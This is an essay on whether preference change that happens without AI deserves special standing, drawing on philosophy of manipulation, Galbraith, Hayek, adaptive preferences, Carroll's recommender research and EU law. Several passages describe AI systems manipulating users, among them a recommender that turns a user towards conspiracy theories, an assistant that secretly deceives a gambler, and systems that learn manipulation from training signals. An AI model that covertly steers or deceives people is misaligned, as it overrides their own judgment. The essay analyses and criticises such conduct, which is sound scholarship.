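Friends, newspapers, advertisers and political parties all try to influence people, and they often want different things. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be stable for this reason, but they offer no data to support the suggestion.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the case for priority. Suppose 100 influences each push someone's wish for a product up or down by one unit, independently and with equal probability. The typical net movement is about the square root of 100, or 10 units. If one system controls all 100 pushes and sends them in the same direction, the movement is 100 units. The difference is even greater across a population, because independent pushes move some people up and others down, leaving the average almost unchanged, while a single system that serves millions of people can move the average.

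An optimiser, a system that searches for ways to raise its score, can also correct its failures. If a man ignores a recommendation, the recommender can try something else, whereas a billboard he ignores stays the same. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, thinks such correction explains how manipulation undermines freedom. Yaffe imagines two prisoners who grow up in dark rooms. The first has a captor who wants him too docile to threaten a monarch, and the second suffers the same confinement through bad luck. If the first prisoner starts to develop an independent streak, his captor acts to make him docile again. Nothing corrects the second prisoner in this way, so "fewer lives are available" to the first. Yaffe allows that something without intentions, such as a robotic tutor, could do the correcting, so his idea could apply to recommenders whether or not they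 have intentions.

People have had time to get used to the older influences as well. Most adults know that adverts are meant to sell them something and discount them accordingly. They may be less guarded with an AI assistant that spent the morning helping them with their tax return.

*Performative power*, a concept in Ammann's essay, helps show when one company's influence is large enough to worry about. Hardt and colleagues define it as a firm's ability to change the participants in an algorithmic system it runs. With enough of this power, a firm can make its own predictions come true instead of having to predict people as they are. Hardt's group developed the measure to study competition in digital markets. It fits the argument well because a platform with strong rivals should find it harder to change a whole population.

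The argument's weak point is its assumption that scattered influences balance out. No bookmaker pays for adverts that discourage betting. Suppose each push moves people one unit, with 60 of every 100 pushes going up and 40 going down. On average, 100 pushes then leave people 20 units higher, and 10,000 pushes leave them 2,000 units higher, while the random variation around that average grows only from about 10 units to about 100. When pushes lean one way, adding more therefore makes a net shift in that direction more certain. Advertisers can also track and adjust, for example by showing people a product on other websites after they have viewed it once.

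A change can also be objectionable without tracking. De Marco and Cyr point out that the manipulators in the standard philosophical cases could die as soon as they had altered someone's values. They could then no longer monitor or correct their victims, who would seem no freer as a result.

A defender can accept all this and narrow the claim, so that drift has priority only where influences really compete and people can recognise them, and not where a whole industry pushes people the same way. But the priority would then depend on competition, which AI could increase. Someone who consults assistants from three rival companies may meet more disagreement than someone who reads one newspaper, unless the assistants have similar training and lean the same way. Ammann cites research in which recommenders made the content they offered less diverse. The commenter from Carroll's team replies that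 researchers have mostly studied this as an accidental side effect of systems that optimise only for the next click. Such systems can narrow people's tastes, but they are not optimisers steadily pushing millions of people towards a chosen goal.

### A life as the work of the person living it

Some people would be uneasy even about a system that openly steered everyone towards excellent preferences, because they think a life should be shaped by the person living it and the people around them. A woman who takes up cycling because her sister bought a bicycle owes her new taste to someone who knows her, will ride with her, and may well pick up some of her tastes in return. A recommender can change her tastes without any such relationship. Her clicks alter what it shows her, but she can't question it or object to its influence as she could with her sister. She might come to love cycling just as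 much either way, and still have reason to care that she and her sister arrived at it together.

An old objection is that nobody creates themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Galen Strawson's version. People choose what seems to them worth choosing. To be ultimately responsible for a choice, they would also have to be responsible for the fact that it seemed worth making. That would take an earlier choice, which would depend on what seemed worth choosing then, and so on. Only an act of self-creation could end the regress, and no one can perform one. The woman's first tastes, for example, came from her genes, her parents and television.

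Some philosophers ask for less than self-creation. They think it is enough that people can change themselves and so become responsible for the selves that result. Aristotle suggested something similar when he argued that a careless person can be responsible for being careless if the carelessness came from earlier choices. In this sense people can be responsible, to a greater or lesser degree, for who they become, even though they didn't choose how they started out.

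That is enough to defend the ideal, but unassisted drift matches it only loosely. Such drift includes the influence of the sister's bicycle and also of the manufacturer's advertising campaign. A woman who asks an assistant to help her learn to enjoy opera, and keeps at it for a year, directs the change in her tastes even though the assistant causes part of it. She has done more to shape her own tastes than someone who picks up a liking for pop songs from the radio in a shop.

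### Same values, different histories

The appeal to self-authorship assumes that the source of a preference can matter even when the preference itself is the same. Philosophers have tested this idea with cases of extreme manipulation, mainly to study moral responsibility, meaning whether someone deserves praise or blame for an action. But De Marco and Cyr report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that John Martin Fischer thinks people's reactions to the victims really track a loss of autonomy, and that he doesn't consider autonomy necessary for responsibility. If he is right, the cases are better evidence about preference change than about blame.

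In Alfred Mele's most famous pair of cases, Ann acquired her values in the ordinary way, while neuroscientists gave Beth identical values by manipulating her. In Cyr's version (*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, 2019), Beth is a talented student with hobbies and friends, but her professor wants her to do nothing but study. When persuasion fails, the professor has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on the camping trip she had planned. She weighs up the reasons and stays at home. Her present state of mind is that of a person acting on values she accepts, but Mele calls what she has "ersatz self-government".

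Another of Mele's pairs involves killing. Chuck enjoys killing, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself out of his reluctance to be cruel. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's overnight, and she wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Many people blame Chuck for what he does but don't blame Sally, although their motives and powers of reasoning are similar.

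Harry Frankfurt rejected this judgment. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that, if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Another defense of Beth's responsibility is that nobody fully controls how they acquire their values, so her history is only an odd example of something that happens to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this comparison could instead mean that everyone else is as unfree as she seemed to be.

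Mele's own conclusion is narrower than his stories might suggest. In his view a person is not responsible for an action when all of the following hold:

- For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and the person was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, without the person's consent, suddenly and radically changed the values.
- Nothing that remains of the old values could lead the person to act differently.

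A recommender that makes a man keener on betting over six months more closely resembles a milder case of Mele's, which De Marco (2022) discusses in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, and every day he feels a few urges that he could resist. Suppose someone uses subliminal messages to give him about one such urge a day, and he gives in 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the normal way. So when an influence is weak, its source may do little to excuse the person. Carl could still have a strong complaint against whoever sent the messages, and a gambler who takes full responsibility for his bets could have one against an app.

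Mele also requires only that people lack a certain kind of bad history, not that they have a good one. His reason is that a being who sprang into existence with a full set of beliefs and values, if such a being is possible, might be responsible for the first thing it does, despite having no past. Applied to preferences, this would mean that a change gains no credit from having happened without AI, because it only avoids one possible defect and may have others.

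### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom offers a more radical challenge to the idea that the source matters. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill a man called White, and meets the conditions that many philosophers consider sufficient for responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, and this makes him selfish enough to decide on murder.
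2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum in advance to reason in this way.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society, which instilled the same tendencies in him.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything people do.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. He wants to show that people can't deserve blame for actions that earlier causes determined. But the sequence also matters for preference change, because the selfish society works much like advertising and social pressure, and the button resembles the most intrusive AI system imaginable. If nothing relevant separates the two, the origin of unassisted drift can't justify giving it priority.

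Michael McKenna accepts the steps but works through them in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and should suspend judgment about him. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, that person should also suspend judgment about the Plum with the button. Philosophers who argue this way often mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. McKenna and Pereboom disagree about whether Plum can be responsible, but neither relies on a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

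Other philosophers argue that there is such a difference. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that the direct manipulation in the first case damages Plum's ability to act intentionally, which would make the argument fail at its first step. More commonly, philosophers explain what goes wrong in manipulation in one of two ways. Some think the problem is that another agent has imposed their will on the victim. Others think the problem is that the process bypassed the victim's capacities to assess, endorse and revise their own values, regardless of who or what was behind it.

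Natalie's case favours the bypassing explanation. She is as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm over her house gives her a killer's values while she sleeps. Many people would excuse her too, although nobody manipulated her. Ernie's case favours the explanation that appeals to another agent. A goddess creates the embryo that will grow into Ernie, knowing that this will lead him to perform a particular action thirty years later. He develops normally and nothing bypasses his capacities, yet many people hesitate to hold him fully responsible. De Marco and Cyr suspect that every theory of manipulation will have to accept some counterintuitive result.

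Xiaofei Liu is willing to accept one. In a further variation, a machine that no agent designed or controls sends out random radio signals that shape Plum's character and reasoning. Liu argues that this Plum is no different from an ordinary person and is responsible for killing White. De Marco replies that if the signals suddenly overturned Plum's values, he has the same excuse as Sally. If they only nudged him, he may not, since everyday influences probably often bypass people's control without removing their responsibility.

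Neither explanation favours preference drift just because no AI was involved. If the problem is that another agent imposes their will, a bookmaker's campaign could be a worse source of preferences than a recommender whose makers only wanted accurate predictions. If the problem is bypassing, a reviewer has to examine how each influence worked on the person, because the presence or absence of AI doesn't show whether bypassing occurred.

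### Judging a change by how far the person directed it

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann proposes a test designed for changes in people's values rather than for blame. Under this test, a change is illegitimate when the person lacks the ability to determine it and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes that ability. The test concerns how the change came about, not whether the new value is good, so a designer can apply it without first listing desirable preferences.

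Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a long series of jazz videos. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's change falls between the two, because no one coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz and the recommender served a company's commercial interests.

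Daniel and Elsa both changed without AI, so a reviewer who gave priority to unassisted drift would treat their changes alike. Ammann's test distinguishes between them, and it also works for people who use AI. If Daniel had asked a chatbot to plan his listening and argued with it about which records to skip, his change would be about as self-directed as before.

Ammann expects recommenders to do badly on this test. People take little active part in the changes that recommenders cause. The ordering of items makes it harder for them to change course, as does material that grips people regardless of what they value. But advertising does many of the same things, and Ammann cites its reach into private life, through phones and televisions, to illustrate how far such influence can go.

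The test needs more work before anyone can apply it to difficult cases. Self-determination and the ability to change course can conflict, as they do for Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. She directed the change by making the rule, but the rule is useful because she can't easily escape it later. Children have very little control over how their parents shape them, but few people think this makes an ordinary upbringing illegitimate. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and intends to test it on parenting and education.

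Even in this rough form, Ammann's test can support giving priority to unassisted drift only where the drift is more self-directed than the change a system would put in its place. That may often be true when, without a feed, a person would be influenced by friends they can argue with. It is less likely for the man who sees betting adverts whenever he watches football, since he didn't ask for them and can't turn them off without missing the match. If he asked Assistant A to filter them out and can switch it off whenever he likes, staying at 4 is more his own doing than rising to 7 would have been. If A filters them without telling him, he has directed neither outcome, and the test gives him no reason to prefer the one that would have happened without A.

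## The case that unassisted drift has no special standing

The technical papers call unassisted drift "natural," which makes it sound healthy. People who deny that it has special standing think the word is misleading, because most of this drift comes from the influence of other people.

### What "natural" can mean

Mill's essay *Nature*, published in 1874, after his death, distinguishes two main meanings of the word. In the wide sense, nature is everything that happens, together with its causes. A ship floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree blown into the water, so it is as natural as the tree. In the narrow sense, nature is only what happens without anyone's deliberate action.

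Neither meaning can guide action. In the wide sense, people cannot help following nature, since a man who swallows poison obeys its laws as much as a man who eats his dinner. In the narrow sense, following nature would rule out almost everything people do on purpose. Digging, building and wearing clothes all interfere with how things would otherwise have gone, and people admire bridges and lightning rods because they interfere. Nature also kills everyone, often slowly, so Mill asks why the rule would not cover killing if nature's doing something were reason enough to do it. Anyone who answers that people should copy only the good parts of nature is already using another standard to pick them out.

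If "natural" covers everything that happens, a taste that someone got from a recommender is as natural as any other. If it excludes deliberate human influence, hardly any adult's tastes are natural, because parents, teachers and shopkeepers have deliberately shaped them. "Natural preference shift" fits neither meaning, because it covers everything except the effects of the product under review. Suppose a bookmaker's AI system sends a man an advert that makes him keener to gamble. A reviewer judging the man's personal assistant will call the change unassisted drift, while a reviewer judging the bookmaker's system will call it an induced shift. Since the label depends on which system is under review, it can't be used to judge whether the change was good.

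Mill's argument also applies to the weaker view that drift is only *presumed* acceptable. His target was any doctrine that attaches merit to following nature "in any mode or degree", and a presumption is a degree of merit. He did approve of studying nature. A person crossing a narrow bridge without a railing needs to know something about balance, and a designer who wants to help a gambler needs to know how the gambler's wish to gamble will change if left alone. That knowledge is useful whatever the designer decides, but it isn't a reason to let the change happen.

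### Wants that sellers create

On Mill's argument, drift is neither good nor bad. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave a reason to discount a large part of it in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). Other economists defended ever-higher production because people urgently wanted the goods. Galbraith replied that this defence fails if production creates the wants it satisfies.

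In *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. Galbraith thinks it would be kind to find him some, however silly the want. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether to keep looking for shirts or try to get rid of the demons.

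For example, a household that wants 10 things and has 6 is 4 short. Factories supply 3 more, while their advertising and the sight of the neighbours' purchases add 3 new wants. The household now has 9 things, wants 13 and is still 4 short. Galbraith concluded that economists can't assume people are better off when production is higher, because they may be only as well off as before.

Galbraith thought wants arise from production in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and companies advertise. In a later edition of The Affluent Society, he put American advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though he allowed that not all of it went on creating wants. He also argued that wants which advertisers can create must be weak, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. That inference is shaky, because an advert may start a gambling habit that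 later feels as pressing as hunger.

The rest of Galbraith's argument doesn't depend on how strong the wants are. He objected to the circularity of crediting a process with meeting a want that it created. The recommender that turned Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories, and was then rewarded for showing him more of them, is an example. Another is a bookmaker whose adverts raise a man's wish to gamble from 4 to 7, and who then defends the business by pointing to public demand.

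A reviewer who treats unassisted drift as the standard would object when the recommender creates a want and then satisfies it, but not when the bookmaker does. The reviewer would give the recommender no credit for wants it created, but would treat the 7 that the bookmaker created as where the man was heading anyway. Training can build in the same difference, since the penalised recommender that Carroll and colleagues designed would earn some of its points by meeting demand that the bookmaker had created. If the platform also sells advertising space to the bookmaker, one company is both creating the want and collecting credit for satisfying it, and a reviewer using this baseline would miss the connection.

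### Nearly every want comes from someone else

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that people would not have most of their wants without other people. He thought innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, but he denied that the others matter less for being learned. If learned wants were worthless, he argued, nearly all art would be worthless too. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature.

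Novels are a good counterexample because the people who produce literature do create the want for it, as Galbraith's condition requires. But the example proves less than Hayek needed. People who are glad to have acquired a taste for Austen usually value what reading has added to their lives, not just the relief of getting the next book. Galbraith could accept that. He objected to treating the satisfaction of a want as reason enough for the production that caused it, and his objection still applies where the want has no other justification. Wanting to gamble at 7 out of 10 may have little other justification, unlike wanting to read novels.

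Hayek also accused Galbraith of confusing influence with control. Phrases such as "the fruit of production" suggest that producers *determine* what people want, when each producer is only one influence among many and customers still choose between their offers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a short biography by the economist David Henderson, offers General Motors as evidence on Hayek's side. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that, for most people, the proper shape of a car would be whatever the manufacturers decreed. General Motors then had about half of the American market, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half. The decline is good evidence that one very large firm couldn't make people want its cars, but it has no bearing on whether the car makers together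 taught Americans to want cars. Hayek himself accepted that producers' combined efforts help shape what people want.

Hayek's argument is that we can't dismiss a woman's love of cycling merely by tracing it to a manufacturer's campaign, because the same reasoning would dismiss a love of Jane Austen's novels. This defends unassisted drift, but it defends tastes that people get from AI systems equally well. If a want learned from a novelist or a shop window can be worth having, so can one learned from a recommender. Anyone who uses Hayek's argument to defend drift and still condemns what AI systems do to preferences has to find some other difference between the two kinds of influence.

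His concession suggests one, which is how far rival influences hold each other in check. But if an AI assistant is dangerous because it has no rivals, a state broadcaster with no rivals is dangerous for the same reason. This is an argument against concentrated influence of any kind, and it gives no reason to favor a change just because an AI system played no part in it.

### Wanting less because there is less to have

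Influence can also take wants away. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose someone uses the fox's preferences to decide whether he should have any grapes. Excluding him appears to do him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. They involve a circle much like Galbraith's, except that here the exclusion produces the preference that is then used to justify it.

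In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen accepts that the contentment is worth something, but he doesn't think anyone could believe that such a person is doing well. He writes that people who have met with nothing but defeat often lack the courage to desire what luckier people desire "with easy confidence". They may still value those things, because someone can value a thing and yet have learned to be happy without it. Desires are therefore evidence of what people value, but they tend to understate it when people are deprived.

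Martha Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) that women's preferences have often adjusted to their second-class status, so a government that measures progress by how well it satisfies existing preferences will be biased towards leaving things as they are. She and Sen would ask instead what people are able to do and to be, which they call capabilities. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum also argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for policy. Her list of central capabilities includes many things that people have long preferred not to grant to women.

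Treating unassisted drift as a standard creates the bias she describes. Suppose a girl's wish to study is 6 out of 10 when she is twelve. Hardly any girls in her village stay on at school, and by eighteen she has given up hope and her wish has fallen to 2. An assistant that kept telling her about scholarships would have left it at 6. If unassisted drift is the baseline, the assistant's designer must defend an induced shift of +4, while nobody has to defend the fall from 6 to 2.

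The designer could easily defend the +4, so a reviewer who only presumes that drift is acceptable would clear the assistant. The presumption would do harm if another assistant never mentioned scholarships and left the girl at 2. That assistant's induced shift would be 0, so a reviewer who investigates only departures from drift would have no reason to examine it.

Adapting to one's options isn't always a loss, though. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to prefer swimming has adapted much as the fox did, and is better off for it. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn 2011) separates the two cases by whether the influence was covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. The runner can say why she took up swimming, and if she set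 out to enjoy it, she was doing what Elster and Colburn call character planning. Colburn also mentions a mixed case, in which someone knowingly asks an expert in covert persuasion to change them. A gambler would be doing this if he told an assistant to wean him off betting by methods he wouldn't notice.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that people acquire covertly. Bruckner regards many adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing, and would distinguish the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The fox's new taste would pass if he thought it over and endorsed it. This test respects the person's own judgment, but Sen's contented man could pass it too, because whatever made him content may also have shaped the standards he would judge by. Requiring him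 to reflect with full information might solve this, but Bruckner considers that far too demanding and accepts that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) goes further, arguing that if the typical examples are bad at all, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The problem with the girl's 2 might then be the education she missed, which we can see without a theory of how preferences form. This argument suits people who deny that drift has special standing, since they don't think a preference earns credit from its origin. They can still use the girl to show that unassisted change sometimes ends badly, but they can't call every adapted preference suspect, because that would be judging preferences by their origin.

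### Shelves that someone has to stack

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Richard Thaler, an economist, argue that a designer often cannot leave people's preferences alone. They imagine a cafeteria manager who discovers that customers take more of whatever they see first. She has to put something first, and she could choose it for the customers' health, for her profits or at random. She can't defer to what customers would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the order of the dishes. Sunstein and Thaler think she should arrange the food to make customers better off by their own standards, while still offering every dish.

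A video platform must show some videos before others, so what people would have wanted "without the recommender" depends on what the platform offers in its place. Preferences could drift differently with a list of the newest videos, or an empty search box, than with the random feed that Carroll and colleagues used.

The cafeteria argument applies only where somebody must arrange things one way or another, as on a platform that already exists. It doesn't show that giving someone a new assistant is no different from leaving them without one. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every kind. A manager who arranges the dishes at random affects what people eat without trying to change their tastes.

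The economist Robin Hanson worries about drift in whole cultures. People often trust inherited values because they have stood the test of time, but Hanson thinks that test has largely stopped. There used to be many small cultures, and war, famine and disease weeded out those with damaging habits. Today a few very large cultures share many of their values, change them quickly and rarely collapse. With less variety and weaker selection, values can drift in harmful directions without being corrected. His main example is the unplanned fall in birth rates below the level needed to keep populations steady.

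If Hanson is right, it is harder to argue that competing influences keep drift in check. Advertisers compete for customers within a culture, whereas he thinks competition between entire ways of life kept values sound. But by "harmful" he mainly means harmful to a culture's survival, and a culture can survive while treating its members badly. Birth rates have fallen partly because women have more choice about education and work, and Nussbaum would count that choice as progress. Hanson gives people a reason to distrust drift, but many would reject his standard for judging it.

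### What would entitle a machine to join in

None of these arguments shows that an AI system may push people towards better preferences. In his essay, Mill agreed with Alexander Pope that it would be silly to expect gravity to cease when someone walks by. But he said that a man who killed a passer-by by hurling stones would rightly be convicted of murder, even if he offered the same excuse. The fact that falling rocks also kill people does not excuse him. Similarly, a company that steers its users can't defend itself by pointing out that advertisers were already steering them.

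Imagine an assistant that secretly feeds a gambler exaggerated stories of ruined families and lowers his wish to gamble from 7 to 2. Even if bookmakers had raised it to 7, so that nobody need regret the drop, that wouldn't justify deceiving him. The bookmakers' conduct doesn't make the assistant's any more honest, and both have changed his wishes without asking him. The assistant's designers need a further justification, such as that the man had asked for this, or that he was in serious danger and nothing gentler would have worked.

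Hayek suspected Galbraith of treating the claim that people's wants are contrived as a licence to make them spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. Whether or not that is fair to Galbraith, the inference is bad. If other people can so easily contrive what someone wants, they can presumably also contrive a reformer's ideas about what everyone ought to want.

Even people who agree that existing preferences are a poor guide disagree about who should choose a better direction. Sen has been reluctant to say which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum thinks this leaves his approach too vague, because some freedoms are trivial and others are bad. She offers a list of ten capabilities, but she means it as a basis for constitutional principles, which each society would work out in more detail for itself and could revise. A company training an assistant has no comparable process or mandate.

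One option is to consult people. Li describes research in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed what rules AI systems should follow and came up with different rules from the developers'. Li favours involving such groups but warns that this gives them the work of stating their values, and that the results may depend on whether a community has the institutions to deliberate well. Steering everyone in one agreed direction would also reduce cultural variety, which Hanson says is already lacking.

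Nussbaum distinguishes pushing people to live in ways one thinks valuable from putting them in a position to choose. When India reserved a third of the seats on village councils for women, it changed what women could do without requiring any of them to want a seat. An assistant could take a similar approach by making sure the girl knows about the scholarships, and by offering to filter out betting adverts for the gambler and accepting his answer. Its designers would need much less agreement about what people should want than if they tried to change people's preferences. But they would still have to decide which scholarships to list first, and how often to repeat the offer after the gambler declines.

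## Using unassisted drift to measure influence without treating it as right

A designer can accept all of Mill's and Galbraith's arguments against "natural" wants and still need to know how far an assistant has moved its users. On the measurement-only view, if Assistant A's filter leaves the gambler's wish at 4 instead of 7, the −3 measures only how far A moved him. Whether the designer did anything wrong depends on a separate test, such as whether the man asked for the change, whether anyone deceived him, or whether he ended up worse off.

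This view holds designers responsible for the difference their systems make, while conceding that betting adverts may have produced the 7. A separate test settles what is acceptable, but the size of the difference still matters. An assistant that exaggerates the dangers of betting has deceived the man whatever the effect, but a five-point fall in his wish to bet matters more to him than a fall of a tenth of a point. A company that wants to undo the effect of the deception also needs to know how large it was.

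### From measuring to scoring

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues lean towards using unassisted drift to measure influence, and they never argue that such drift is good. They write that "we don't know what good shifts are" and hope that little will go badly wrong if a recommender stays near shifts they have some confidence in. They admit that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so they treat a large departure from those shifts only as a reason to investigate.

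The researchers go beyond measuring influence when they rank recommenders. They score each one by adding its engagement, the value of its picks by people's starting preferences, and the value of the same picks by unassisted preferences. They consider the total a better proxy for "true value" than any of the three scores alone. The total is 6.33 for the long-run recommender without a penalty, 9.69 for the short-run one and 16.05 for the penalized one. Ranking by engagement alone would reverse the order. The researchers describe the sum as hedging their bets, which is reasonable when nobody knows the right standard. But it gives unassisted drift a third of the weight in judging a recommender. Someone who only wanted to measure influence would report the three scores separately and use another test to judge the recommenders.

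In 2024, Carroll and a different group of colleagues gave a reason why that test has to come from outside the numbers. Their example, in which a system converts Bob to conspiracy theories, consists of two states of mind, two actions and some scores. They point out that changing only the story can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system gets Bob to go running. He hates the first run (−100) and enjoys every later one (+100), though his old self would have wanted none of them. The induced shift is the same as before, but far fewer people would object. The researchers conclude that the structure of such a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. They label Bob's original state "natural" in the conspiracy version, and by the same convention his natural state in the running version is not wanting to run.

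### Worse off than one would have been

Philosophers who write about harm often use the same kind of baseline. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The account doesn't imply that things would have been good without the event. If a drug lets a dying woman live two years instead of one, it has benefited her by a year, even though the baseline, death after one year, is bad.

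So using a baseline to measure influence doesn't require approving of the baseline. But the account of harm relies on a scale of better and worse, which an induced shift in preference lacks. Losing a year of life is bad for almost anyone, whereas a three-point change in a wish to gamble is neither good nor bad until somebody evaluates it. Judging the change by what the man wants gives different answers depending on his score, because his wants are what changed. At 7 he is pleased to have a betting app on his phone, but at 4 he would have found it a nuisance. To say whether he is worse off, a reviewer needs measures that don't change with his preferences, such as his debts, his sleep and whether he still sees his friends.

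Even making someone worse off doesn't always wrong them. A woman who opens a better café leaves the owner of the old one poorer than he would have been, but she hasn't wronged him. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) argues that when lawmakers cite harm to justify a criminal prohibition, they should count only setbacks to people's interests that also wrong them. His proposal has the same structure as the measurement-only view. A comparison establishes the setback, and a further condition establishes the wrong. Like unassisted drift, the comparison gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where something else would have caused the same loss anyway.

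### A decision they would not otherwise have taken

Two European laws combine a comparison with a further condition in a similar way. The older, the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), covers businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they use AI. A business materially distorts a consumer's behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". Under the directive's general test, in Article 5(2) as adopted, such a practice is unfair only if it is also "contrary to the requirements of professional diligence", meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader.

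A shop that cuts its prices sells people things they would not otherwise have bought. The price cut changes their decisions without impairing their ability to make them, so the general test does not prohibit it.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems, and *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists the conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must be selling, supplying or using an AI system that uses either techniques that influence people without their awareness or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

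A system may learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The Commission explains that this can happen through its training data, or because manipulation raises its score when people rate its replies. The guidelines cite a 2023 paper by Carroll and others for the point about training data.

In these laws, "otherwise" means without the practice in question but with everything else unchanged. Other companies' advertising is therefore part of the legal baseline, just as it is part of unassisted drift. Neither law treats the baseline as an ideal. In the Commission's example, a person becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider of an AI system could not have foreseen. The provider isn't responsible, but that doesn't make the depression acceptable.

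The laws also mostly avoid estimating what would have happened otherwise. Under the directive, an authority must prove that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, but not that it actually distorted anyone's behaviour. The average consumer is a legal standard, defined as a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so courts do not have to establish what percentage of real shoppers a practice misled. The Commission applies the same approach to the AI Act. If a system tailors its manipulation too closely for the average-person standard to be useful, authorities may consider particular individuals instead.

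This makes it harder for the designer of Assistant B, which promotes bets, to defend it by pointing to the betting adverts. An authority can ask how B's techniques tend to affect people, without working out what one man would have wanted after six months of football matches. It is uncertain how far an authority can rely on this approach, because the provision still refers to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

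The conditions about means and harm can lead to different verdicts. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language, which is not manipulation if the system is open about what it does and users freely consent. In another, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission places the chatbot outside the ban because giving up smoking is not a significant harm. A reviewer who cared only about means would want to know whether the smokers had agreed to the techniques. So anyone who adopts the measurement-only view still has to choose the second test, and that choice can matter more than the measurement.

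The AI Act's ban is deliberately narrow. An assistant that secretly weaned a gambler off betting with made-up stories might well escape it for the same reason as the chatbot. The Commission also notes that advertising is not manipulative in itself. The AI Act doesn't cover a bookmaker's billboard, but the directive can apply to both the billboard and the assistant. In that respect, the directive is closer to the idea that influence should face the same test whether or not it comes from AI.

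Both provisions are in force in December 2026. The AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator also notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A regulation amending the Act took effect in July 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, lists delays to the rules for high-risk systems and new bans on AI-generated sexual material, but no change to the ban on manipulation. The new bans have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

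The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new law would keep most of the directive's substance, but as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and list designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal by mid-November.

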